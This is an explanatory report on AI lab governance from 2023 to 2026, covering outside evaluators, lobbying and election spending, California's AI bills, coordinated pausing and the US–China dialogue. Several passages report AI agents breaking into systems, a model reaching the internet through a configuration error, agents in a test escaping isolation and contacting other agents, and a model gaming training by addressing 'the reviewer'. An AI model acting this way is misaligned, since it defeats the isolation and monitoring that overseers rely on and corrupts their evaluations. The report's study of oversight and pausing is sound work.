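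Transluce faces a stricter limit on what it can publish about internal-only models. According to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, it will have access to at least one such model but may not publish any results about them, so the public will learn nothing from this pilot about the kind of model that ran most of the agents in the July attack.

But Transluce's full findings will go to the non-profit's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release. Transluce can also complain to the committee about the access it is given. Bad findings will therefore reach people who can act on them, provided that they are willing to overrule the executives.

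### What the Accord and the law require

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence increased the number of companies that have promised outside checks from two to six. Under its terms, as CNBC quotes them, a company should "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". Either a six-week review of one set of tests or a permanent team with access to everything might satisfy that wording. OpenAI says its pilots support its commitments under the Accord, which is plausible. On 3 December, the signatories set an end-of-year deadline for hiring an auditor, which leaves enough time to sign a contract but hardly enough to complete an audit.

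By December 2026, METR had started work inside Anthropic, and Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI were due to begin. Apollo's four months run into 2027. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow their pilot with a broader assessment early that year but have not settled the details. Illinois will not require audits until 2028. Until then, a lab that dislikes what its evaluators publish under the voluntary Accord can look for other evaluators.

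## Influence on public opinion and law, 2023 to 2026

The White House Accord is voluntary, so a lab can leave it, but a law would be binding. Labs have therefore tried to influence legislation and the voters who elect lawmakers.

### Five channels

A lab can publish research, launch products, make public statements, lobby officials or give money to election campaigns. These actions affect different things, so a lab would need different evidence to know whether each had worked.

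| Channel | What it can change | How a lab could tell |
|---|---|---|
| Published research | What officials, experts and rivals believe about a risk | A regulator or another lab adopts the test or the safeguard |
| Launches and demonstrations | How powerful people think AI is, and how much investors put into it | People who saw the demonstration change their views more than similar people who did not |
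| Public statements | What people think should happen, and whether they trust the lab | In an experiment, people picked at random to read the statement answer differently from the rest |
| Lobbying | The wording of a bill, and whether it advances | The next draft contains changes that only the lab had asked for |
| Campaign money | Who wins, and which positions candidates dare to take | Similar candidates do worse, or change position, where the money went |

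Most of the public evidence is weaker than this. It is mainly spending totals, opinion polls and election results, which seldom show why anyone changed their mind.

### The 2023 dispute over hype

In 2023, Karnofsky advised against hype and against seeking more government attention, partly because he feared that people who learned how powerful AI was would want to build it first. He explained in *Spreading messages to help with the most important century* (2023) that it is easier to understand that AI could soon be extremely powerful than that building it carelessly could be a disaster for everyone, including the builders.

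He contrasted the "competition" frame, which focuses on who develops advanced AI first, with the "caution" frame, in which a race leaves everybody worse off. He was most worried about national security officials, who are used to thinking about staying ahead of other countries. He still wanted people to talk about AI, but in enough detail to explain how a system could learn to deceive its developers.

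In February 2023, OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and beyond" argued instead that releasing gradually more powerful systems gives people and institutions time to understand them, adapt and write rules.

Later events support parts of both views. Karnofsky was right in 2023 that investment still had a lot of room to grow, when some people thought it was already too late to avoid hype. Anthropic spent more than 20 times as much on computing power in the third quarter of 2026 as in all of 2023. The competition frame also became government policy. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes President Trump's insistence that the United States put beating China first. Even Anthropic, where Karnofsky now works, uses both frames. In its July 2026 statement on political donations, Anthropic (2026) warns of catastrophic harm and also calls for policies to preserve America's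 lead over authoritarian countries.

However, governments did start to act. In June 2026, the US government halted the launch of Anthropic's Fable model over cybersecurity concerns, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026). Two months earlier, Anthropic had publicised how well Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws, which may have prompted officials to examine the next model more closely.

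Karnofsky also feared that training would teach AI systems to hide bad behaviour, and that the public would then stop worrying. American voters have instead become more worried. This doesn't show that demonstrations worked, because the events that alarmed people in 2026 included break-ins by AI agents and the construction of huge data centres, which no lab had staged to educate the public. It is also impossible to say how much of the race the labs' publicity caused, because there is no comparison case in which they were quieter.

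### SB 1047 and SB 53

In May 2023, Sam Altman told a US Senate committee that the government should license the most capable AI models. The following year, California's legislature considered a milder proposal, SB 1047, by state senator Scott Wiener. It would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, hire an outside auditor every year, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar harm.

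Anthropic wrote in July 2024 that it would support California's SB 1047 only with changes. It wanted legislators to drop a proposed new regulator and narrow the state's power to act before any harm had happened. Legislators made many of the changes in August. Dario Amodei then wrote to the governor, Gavin Newsom, that the new version's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that the company was not certain of this.

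OpenAI opposed the bill that month. It argued in a letter that the federal government should regulate these risks, and that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision in the letter. Google and Meta also opposed the bill. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, supported it, as did more than 100 current and former employees of leading labs, some of them against their own employer's position.

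Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that it covered only the largest models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. Anthropic's influence on the wording is fairly easy to trace by comparing its letter with the amended bill. It is harder to tell how much OpenAI influenced the veto, because investors, academics and members of Congress had also lobbied Newsom, and he might have vetoed the bill anyway.

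Wiener's next bill, SB 53, left out the compulsory audits and the shutdown requirement. Anthropic endorsed it before the legislature's final vote. OpenAI wrote to Newsom in August 2025, asking California to treat companies as compliant if they followed the European code of practice or had a testing agreement with the federal government. OpenAI was also among the companies that lobbied against SB 53, according to the Verge article *OpenAI's president is a Trump mega-donor*. After Newsom signed the bill, OpenAI welcomed it for offering a path towards consistency with federal rules.

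### National rules or state rules

OpenAI's positions are consistent if it wants one set of national rules instead of a different set in each state. A company following 50 different laws may spend a lot on paperwork without making anyone safer. But Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI safety law, so opposing state laws has meant opposing most of the binding rules proposed. In 2025, OpenAI supported a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation (Fortune, 2025). The Senate removed the ban after objections from both parties.

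In September 2026, two months after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI called for mandatory national rules. It may have changed its mind, or it may have been trying to get mild federal rules before more states passed strict ones. OpenAI could make its motive clearer by backing a specific federal bill with penalties and agreeing to leave state laws in force until Congress passed it.

Anthropic has changed its position too. In 2024 it wanted to limit California's power to act before any harm occurred. By July 2026 it wanted governments to be able to verify companies' safety claims, fine them, and slow or block the deployment of models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe. Amodei has called federal laws that override state rules "too blunt", according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026).

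### What lobbying costs

Anthropic first registered to lobby the federal government in 2023 and spent at least $50,000 on lobbying in the third quarter, according to Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023). Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) reports from company filings that Anthropic spent $2.11 million in the third quarter of 2026 and OpenAI spent $1.53 million, both company records. Meta had spent $5.1 million in a single quarter of 2023. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent about 0.02% as much on lobbying as on computing power, so a lack of money probably does not limit its lobbying.

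In its lobbying filings, Anthropic listed child safety, export controls and the electricity costs of data centres. OpenAI's subjects included security tests of frontier models and antitrust protection for companies that share information. Such protection could make it easier for rival labs to cooperate on safety. But companies do not have to declare whether they supported or opposed each measure. According to Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026), declared spending cannot by itself show that any public decision changed.

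Amba Kak, co-director of the AI Now Institute and a former adviser to the Federal Trade Commission, told the *Financial Times* that the companies want supportive industrial policy as much as they want to deter regulation. A lab can therefore lobby for both a safety rule and a subsidy in the same quarter, and the public sees only its total lobbying spending.

### Money in the 2026 elections

A super PAC is an American political committee that can raise and spend unlimited amounts to influence elections. The first big one for AI, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025 and wants light national regulation. A rival network called Public First formed a few months later to support stricter rules. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Leading the Future copied a cryptocurrency group that had spent tens of millions of dollars in 2024 to reward allies and punish opponents.

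Information about the largest known gifts from people and companies close to the labs comes from federal election records and Anthropic's own statement. Reuters, Sledge and The Nation's *Crypto, AI, and AIPAC Super PACs Are Spending in Lockstep Against Progressives* examined the election records.

| Donor | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and their investment firm, which owns part of OpenAI | Leading the Future | $50 million |
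| Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna | Leading the Future | $25 million |
| Greg and Anna Brockman | MAGA Inc., Donald Trump's super PAC | $25 million |
| Anthropic | Public First Action, a non-profit linked to Public First's super PACs | $40 million |
| Dario Amodei | Public First's network | $1 million |

Meta also set up its own super PAC, partly to resist state regulation. OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* says the company has given nothing to super PACs or candidates and describes Brockman's gifts as personal. Brockman and his wife withdrew from a second gift of $25 million after what NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* calls "massive pushback" from OpenAI's employees. Marketplace's *AI spending takes center stage ahead of midterms* (2026) reports that he had come to see the group as a "distraction"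 at the company.

Anthropic allows Public First Action to spend its $40 million on public education and policy work but not on influencing elections. However, if the group no longer has to raise money for education, it can put more of its other donations into campaigns. It does not have to name those other donors.

The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who wrote the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law, and was running for Congress. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him. He lost the Democratic primary in June 2026, so the larger spending was not enough to win the race, though he might have won if neither network had spent anything.

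The campaigns are also weak evidence of what voters think of AI, because many of the advertisements did not mention it. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, analysed more than 300 online video campaigns. Leading the Future's network promoted a Republican in Texas as a "MAGA warrior" and a Democrat in Utah as someone who had "fought back against MAGA".

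Of the 48 congressional candidates Leading the Future backed in the November elections, 41 won, with two races still undecided when NDTV Profit published its figures. Public First won 10 of 17. Leading the Future mostly chose safe seats, so its higher win rate is not evidence that it was better at winning elections. Sledge calculates that only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending went to contested general elections. Leading the Future and a closely linked committee also spent more than $4 million on a Republican senator in South Carolina, who lost.

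Helping a candidate win does not guarantee their support on policy either. The group spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds, Florida's next governor, who then backed state AI regulations that its funders oppose. Wiener, who wrote both California bills, won a seat in Congress with Public First's help. A large campaign fund may still discourage other legislators from proposing rules, but there is no record of the bills they decide not to introduce.

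### What Americans think about AI risk

Americans favoured regulation before most of this money arrived. In September 2025, Gallup found that 80% of US adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant slower development. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) also cites a Pew survey in which nearly equal shares of Republicans and Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life.

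In NBC's exit poll for the November 2026 election, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. In a Data for Progress survey of more than 3,000 likely voters, about three-quarters were less inclined to support a candidate backed by AI super PACs, according to the Arabic news site Arab48 (2026).

These polls asked different questions, so they do not measure a trend. They also leave unclear what kind of harm people had in mind. Someone who expects a data centre to raise her electricity bill and someone who fears that AI will escape human control would give NBC the same answer. In November, 43 cities voted to restrict data centres, but those restrictions would not stop a lab from releasing a dangerous model.

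How much the issue matters to voters is uncertain too. *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* (Daily Caller News Foundation) cites exit polling in which 56% called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their choice. But *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports polls in which voters do not yet rank AI high among the issues that decide their votes. People may call almost any serious subject important when a pollster asks about it directly.

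Such polls also cannot separate the effect of a lab's warnings from that of job losses, hacking incidents or the news. A lab could measure the effect of its message by showing it to a random half of a large sample and asking everyone the same questions a month later.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Critics on both sides accuse AI companies of regulatory capture. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) count a policy as capture only if it goes against the public interest and industry influence brought it about. Under this definition, a law that a company helped to write is not capture if it serves the public interest.

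For the 2024 paper "How Do AI Companies 'Fine-Tune' Policy?", researchers interviewed 17 policy experts from universities, government and civil society, but none from industry, about how AI companies exert influence. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, or steering debate towards some problems and away from others. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, ten mentioned influence over academics, and nine mentioned control over information. These counts don't measure how well each method works.

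The California and New York laws don't fit the oldest version of the charge well, which is that established companies ask for strict rules to keep out new competitors. Small start-ups escape most of the burden, since SB 53 puts its heavier duties on companies with revenue above $500 million, and the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed applied above $100 million, according to Popular Information's *The AI industry’s $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections*. The experts worried more that companies would get weak rules or none. Wei and colleagues also question the sincerity of some companies that accuse others of capture, and cite Andreessen Horowitz, which later became one of Leading the Future's biggest funders.

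Anthropic's proposals also raise suspicions of self-interest. The company wants tighter export controls on advanced chips and action against distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a rival's outputs. Both measures might keep careless people from getting dangerous AI capabilities, but they would also protect Anthropic from competitors.

The usual defense of lobbying by AI labs is that lawmakers need the labs' knowledge. OpenAI says its lobbying gives policymakers "insight into AI and its societal impacts". Wei and colleagues partly agree and consider some industry involvement inevitable and desirable, especially where it gives regulators technical expertise they lack.

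Suppose legislators propose that a lab must repair any model that interferes with monitoring before selling it. A lab whose model has switched off its logging knows better than anyone that the repair takes three months, but it also stands to lose $2 billion in sales. If it tells legislators that the rule is unworkable, it may be wrong even if its facts are right, because legislators also have to count the $5 billion in expected damage that the repair would prevent.

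Wei and colleagues recommend hiring more technical staff in government and funding research from sources outside industry. Legislators could then ask someone other than the lab whether the repair really takes three months. The government's experts would still need access to the model, and the lab would decide whether to grant it unless a law required it to.

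## Pauses and joint slowing, 2023 to 2026

A law requiring labs to fix a model before selling it would amount to a mandatory pause. No such law exists, so people who want labs to pause have mostly had to ask them to do so voluntarily.

### The letter of March 2023

The best-known request for a pause is the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. It asked all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 31,000 people signed, and The Decoder lists Elon Musk, the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and three DeepMind researchers among them. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and asked governments to impose one if the labs did not act quickly.

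No frontier lab announced a pause. Altman said in April 2023 that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed, and that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5. For a while, OpenAI may therefore have been doing what the letter asked, but it had promised nothing and outsiders could not check. Musk incorporated xAI in the same month as the letter, and the company released its first model in November. Google released its Gemini models in December.

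The letter's limit would also have let labs behind OpenAI keep training until they matched GPT-4, while OpenAI paused. In the 2013 race model, safety depends on how far ahead the leader is, so six months of catching up would have made the race more dangerous once the pause ended. The signatories hoped that labs and governments would use the time to agree on safety rules, and such an agreement might have outweighed the added danger.

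In October 2025, the institute published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence. The statement has gathered over 50,000 signatures, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. The ban would last until certain conditions were met, rather than for a fixed time as the 2023 pause would have.

### Coordinated pausing

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of GovAI had already proposed a scheme with conditions in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). It has five steps, shown here with the invented case.

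1. Labs test their models for dangerous capabilities. One lab finds that its new model can switch off the logging on the computer it is working on.
2. The lab pauses certain work, such as training the model further and releasing it.
3. Other labs learn of the result and pause related work, such as training models in a similar way.
4. The labs study the problem and develop safeguards.
5. They resume only when they meet agreed safety conditions.

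The third step could change the lab's calculation. Waiting three months would cost it $2 billion in sales, and the lower risk of an accident is worth only $1 billion to its shareholders. Suppose $1.5 billion of those sales would go to rivals. If the rivals also held back their comparable models, most of those customers would have nowhere better to go, and the cost of waiting might fall to about $0.5 billion. At that cost, even a selfish lab would wait. The cost would fall less if rivals could keep selling older models that were nearly as good.

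Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme:

- Each lab decides for itself, and only public pressure holds it to the pause.
- The labs agree with each other to pause under certain conditions.
- The labs use the same auditor, and agree to pause if any lab's model fails its tests.
- The law requires labs to run the tests and to pause.

All four depend on the quality of the tests. If a failed test would stop a lab's most valuable project, its managers have a reason to test less thoroughly. A shared auditor or a legal duty would weaken that incentive. "Related work" is also hard to define, because a rival may not know whether its own model has the same problem until it tests for it.

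### The competition-law problem

American law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and European law has a similar ban. Agreeing with rivals to hold back a product is also how cartels raise prices.

Good motives may not be a defence under competition law. In 1978, the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe structures. The court held that competitors could not defend such an agreement by arguing that competition was dangerous. A lab that defended a joint pause by saying that racing is unsafe would be making much the same argument. European law, however, allows exceptions for agreements that benefit consumers enough.

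The legal risk differs between the four versions. Separate decisions are the safest voluntary version, because the ban applies to agreements. A shared auditor does not remove the risk, since a court may find that the labs made an agreement through the auditor. If a law ordered the pause, the labs would just be obeying it. Legislators could also exempt safety agreements. OpenAI has lobbied on antitrust protection for companies that share information, but a joint pause would need a broader exemption.

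### What the labs stopped in 2026

The labs' own pauses in 2026 were separate decisions. The table draws on posts by OpenAI and Anthropic, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), and The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). "RL" stands for reinforcement learning.

| Lab | Start | Trigger | What stopped | What went on | Length | Condition for resuming |
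|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | April | Faulty RL tasks | Changes to RL tasks | Testing and repairing the tasks | About a month | Repaired tasks pass a new review |
| OpenAI | After 20 July | Attack on Hugging Face | RL on the latest models meant for release | Other research, customer products | Two weeks | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring |
| OpenAI | Before 18 August | The attack, and rapid progress in its models | Its largest planned RL run | Smaller training runs and tests | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements in place |
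| OpenAI | 7 August | Signs that Astra had critical hacking ability | Astra work below a new security standard | Astra work that met the standard | Varied | Each project moves to a secure system |
| Anthropic | After the July disclosures | Break-ins by Claude during tests | Outside partners' hacking tests of unreleased models | Its own hacking tests, after a brief halt | Several weeks | Partners adopt new precautions |
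| Anthropic | After the July disclosures | The same break-ins | Higher-risk RL tasks for unreleased models | Other RL | Several weeks, longer for some tasks | A new monitor, and human review of some tasks |
| OpenAI | 20 September | A research model reached the internet | Training, testing and internal use of its most capable models with tools | Attempts by agents to break out, as a test | 11 days | Repaired flaws, and no internet access in training |

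None of these pauses lasted close to the six months requested in the 2023 letter. OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents on 20 July. If it paused its largest run that day, the pause lasted 39 days, about a fifth of six months.

The labs themselves decided what to stop and when they had done enough to resume, which matters because a lab can resume with safeguards that still fail. OpenAI resumed its large run in August under new requirements, and 23 days later another research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI detected and contained the incident, so its monitoring had some success, but its isolation had failed again.

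OpenAI used the September pause for a harder test, in which teams of agents tried to escape from its research systems. According to the company's account, quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software, moved between systems, reached the live internet, and communicated with agents they should have been isolated from. OpenAI fixed these flaws before resuming training. It says it found no route to the internet that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors, but this doesn't rule out a route that took more effort.

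Smaller interruptions can also be useful. In February, Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview was learning to cheat during training. The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer", even in tasks where nobody had mentioned one. Because Anthropic caught this early, it had to discard only three days of training before continuing from an earlier copy.

Government orders have affected products more directly than the labs' summer pauses, which left existing products on sale. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 entirely for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full launch of GPT-5.6 because of officials' concerns. On 30 November, Anthropic voluntarily paused the general release of new frontier models, which may cost it sales, but by early December the pause had lasted only days.

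### Calls to slow the whole field

Anthropic distinguishes pacing within a company, where managers put safety ahead of speed, from pacing across the field, which needs coordination between companies and governments. The 2026 pauses were all within individual companies, though staff at several labs wanted pacing across the field.

On 28 July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They believed the world did not yet have the tools to deliberately control the pace of automated AI research, so they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. They did not ask for an immediate pause. Two days later the letter had more than 1,200 signatures.

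The signatories included Amodei and at least three other founders of Anthropic, as well as junior staff. Anthropic also endorsed the letter, and Zvi quotes the endorsement in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. A lab gives up little by supporting such a letter, since it calls for the government to act first. But anyone who signed will find it harder to claim later that slowing down is unthinkable.

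The heads of the labs wanted different institutions to manage the pace. The Next Web's *AI’s fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing* compares their proposals from that month:

- Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block a model's release, as the aviation regulator can ground an aircraft.
- Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, wanted a body that companies would fund and the government would oversee, starting with voluntary reviews.
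- Altman wanted an international forum like the one for nuclear energy, which could use access to AI models and markets as leverage.

Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* followed on 12 September. According to the Indian news agency ANI, it proposes three steps: labs would let outside evaluators work inside them, companies would coordinate the pace of progress, and governments would cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed only to letting in outside evaluators, the one step it could take alone.

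Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to match Anthropic on evaluators. Musk posted "Dario is right" but made no commitment on xAI's behalf. Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns, according to the Indian news site ETV Bharat. Several rivals praised Hassabis's July plan, and his company later signed the White House Accord.

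President Trump rejected new guardrails within days of the essay. The Accord he signed at the end of September includes a request that companies use outside auditors, which fits Amodei's first step, but it doesn't limit how fast anyone may develop AI.

New York legislator Alex Bores doubted that the labs meant what they said. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes him complaining that technology companies often say one thing and pay lobbyists to do the opposite. He cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in several states. Labs that want a legal slowdown could show it by supporting bills that require these audits.

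### Does a lab that stops alone lose the lead?

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing belief that slowing down alone would put any lab at too great a disadvantage. In a strict prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whether or not the other does. A lab that stopped would therefore lose out, and its example would not persuade the others to stop.

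OpenAI's summer pauses are the nearest thing to a test, and OpenAI remained competitive after them. While its largest run was on hold, xAI released Grok 4.6 on 12 August. Anthropic followed with Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days later, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). On 7 September, Astra and Fable 5.1 shared first place in the Artificial Analysis ranking. By then OpenAI also had a stronger unreleased model, which it said had proved one of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

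This evidence is weaker than it looks because OpenAI had probably done most of Astra's training before the pauses, and the large run it held back was for future versions. Any lost time would delay later models.

The autumn results are just as hard to interpret. On 22 September, two days after OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, which led the ranking a week later. The pause cannot have caused this, because Anthropic must have trained the model long before. Fable 5.2 led the ranking in November, and OpenAI released its next public flagship eight days after Fable 5.2. OpenAI had lost time on GPT-6.1 Astra, but its decision to shelve that model was separate from the 11-day pause. Anthropic took the lead even though it had also paused some of its own work over the summer.

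So neither company lost its place near the front by pausing for a few weeks. The larger argument is about one lab stopping for six months or a year while its rivals continue at full speed, and nobody has tested a pause that long. A lab that missed several rounds of releases might lose customers and staff, and then the money for its next model.

### Does one lab's example move others?

The clearest case of one lab influencing another involves disclosure. Anthropic says OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face prompted the search that uncovered Claude's own break-ins, so there is evidence of influence beyond the timing.

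The pauses themselves are a less convincing case of one lab following another. OpenAI announced its two-week pause on 18 August, and Anthropic disclosed its own pause on 31 August, as Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports. Anthropic had already been pausing for several weeks by then, so it probably started before OpenAI's announcement. Both companies were responding to break-ins by their own models. OpenAI's example may still have encouraged Anthropic to talk about its pause.

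The promise of embedded evaluators spread to OpenAI and then, in the looser form of the Accord's outside auditors, to four more companies. But evaluators are a much smaller burden than a long pause, and the White House was pressing companies to sign the Accord. The promise's spread is good evidence that labs copy manageable commitments, but almost no evidence that they would copy a burdensome one.

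Other cases count against the claim. xAI is not known to have paused training in response to its rivals' pauses. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, the day before OpenAI resumed, although it restricted access at first. Musk signed the 2023 pause letter but still built a new competitor.

There are too few cases to separate the influence of one lab's example on another from other causes. Two labs with similar models had similar accidents in the same summer, under the same political pressure, and reacted in similar ways. A better test would be a lab that paused without having had an accident of its own and said that a rival's decision had persuaded it. No lab is known to have done this.

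### How labs could check a joint slowdown

If one lab secretly kept working at full speed during a joint slowdown, it could gain a lead over the others. A lab that cannot rule this out has less reason to slow down. Anthropic asks for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism", and verifiability may be the hardest of these requirements to meet.

The labs would have to agree on what to stop. A limit on the computing power of a single training run is fairly easy to measure, but OpenAI's summer pauses applied to particular kinds of reinforcement learning, and its September pause depended on whether a model was using tools. To verify pauses like these, an inspector would need to know what a lab's chips were doing as well as how many were running.

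Satellite pictures and electricity bills can show that a large data centre exists, but they might not show whether a training run there has stopped. OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 chips, which need well over 100 megawatts of electricity. If each chip did the work of two and a half H100s, 100,000 of them would make up about 15% of the computing capacity that Epoch AI attributes to OpenAI. A lab that stopped such a run could use the chips to serve customers instead, and it would use almost as much electricity as before.

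Several kinds of evidence could fill the gap:

- **A count of chips.** Inspectors compare sales records with what they find in data centres, to make a secret site harder to supply.
- **Records of use.** Each site keeps tamper-resistant logs of which jobs ran on which chips, and inspectors check a random sample.
- **People inside.** Embedded evaluators ask staff what they are working on and look for projects missing from the logs.
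- **A way to report cheating.** Employees can tell the inspectors about a secret run without losing their jobs or shares.

Labs invited embedded evaluators in to study safety, but they are also useful for checking whether a lab has paused training. METR's planned work on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, for example, would put outsiders in a good position to notice whether that run had stopped. This is one reason to take Amodei's first step before the others.

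Some activity would remain hard to detect. A lab could keep improving its training methods with small experiments, then move faster when the pause ended. It could also run many copies of an existing model to plan the next one. Closer inspection would catch more of this, but would also expose more commercial and military secrets. Rival governments would probably find that harder to accept than rival companies would.

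An agreement also needs a response to cheating. If the only response is for everyone to resume development, a lab that wants to race loses little by breaking the rules. Governments could instead fine that lab or cut off its supply of chips.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier AI safety, in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The forum publishes work on safety practices, and its members helped set up a fund of more than $10 million for outside research.

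In March 2025, the forum announced that its member companies had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. This could be part of the third step of coordinated pausing, because a lab that found a dangerous ability would have an established way to warn the others, but the agreement did not oblige them to stop anything. The forum is not known to have inspected a lab's computers or arranged a joint pause. All six of those members are American.

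### The US–China dialogue

A slowdown among American labs would leave out Chinese companies, some of which are not far behind. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade talks in September 2026. A few days later, Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold regular talks about AI. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the first were due by November.

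US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the plan in a speech on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as expecting the US and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release. The two countries had also agreed to set up a direct channel to warn each other of serious incidents.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision made with AI, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety. Trump said the same day that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation that would control or stifle the technology, which makes a binding limit on development unlikely for now. The two countries also still disagreed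 about American restrictions on advanced chips.

Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*, a Brazilian news report, reported that the details of the incident channel were still unsettled that day. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in Miami in December. Coordinated pausing requires a way for a lab in one country to warn labs in the other, and the channel could carry such a warning once it works. Neither government has agreed that its companies would stop work on receiving a warning.
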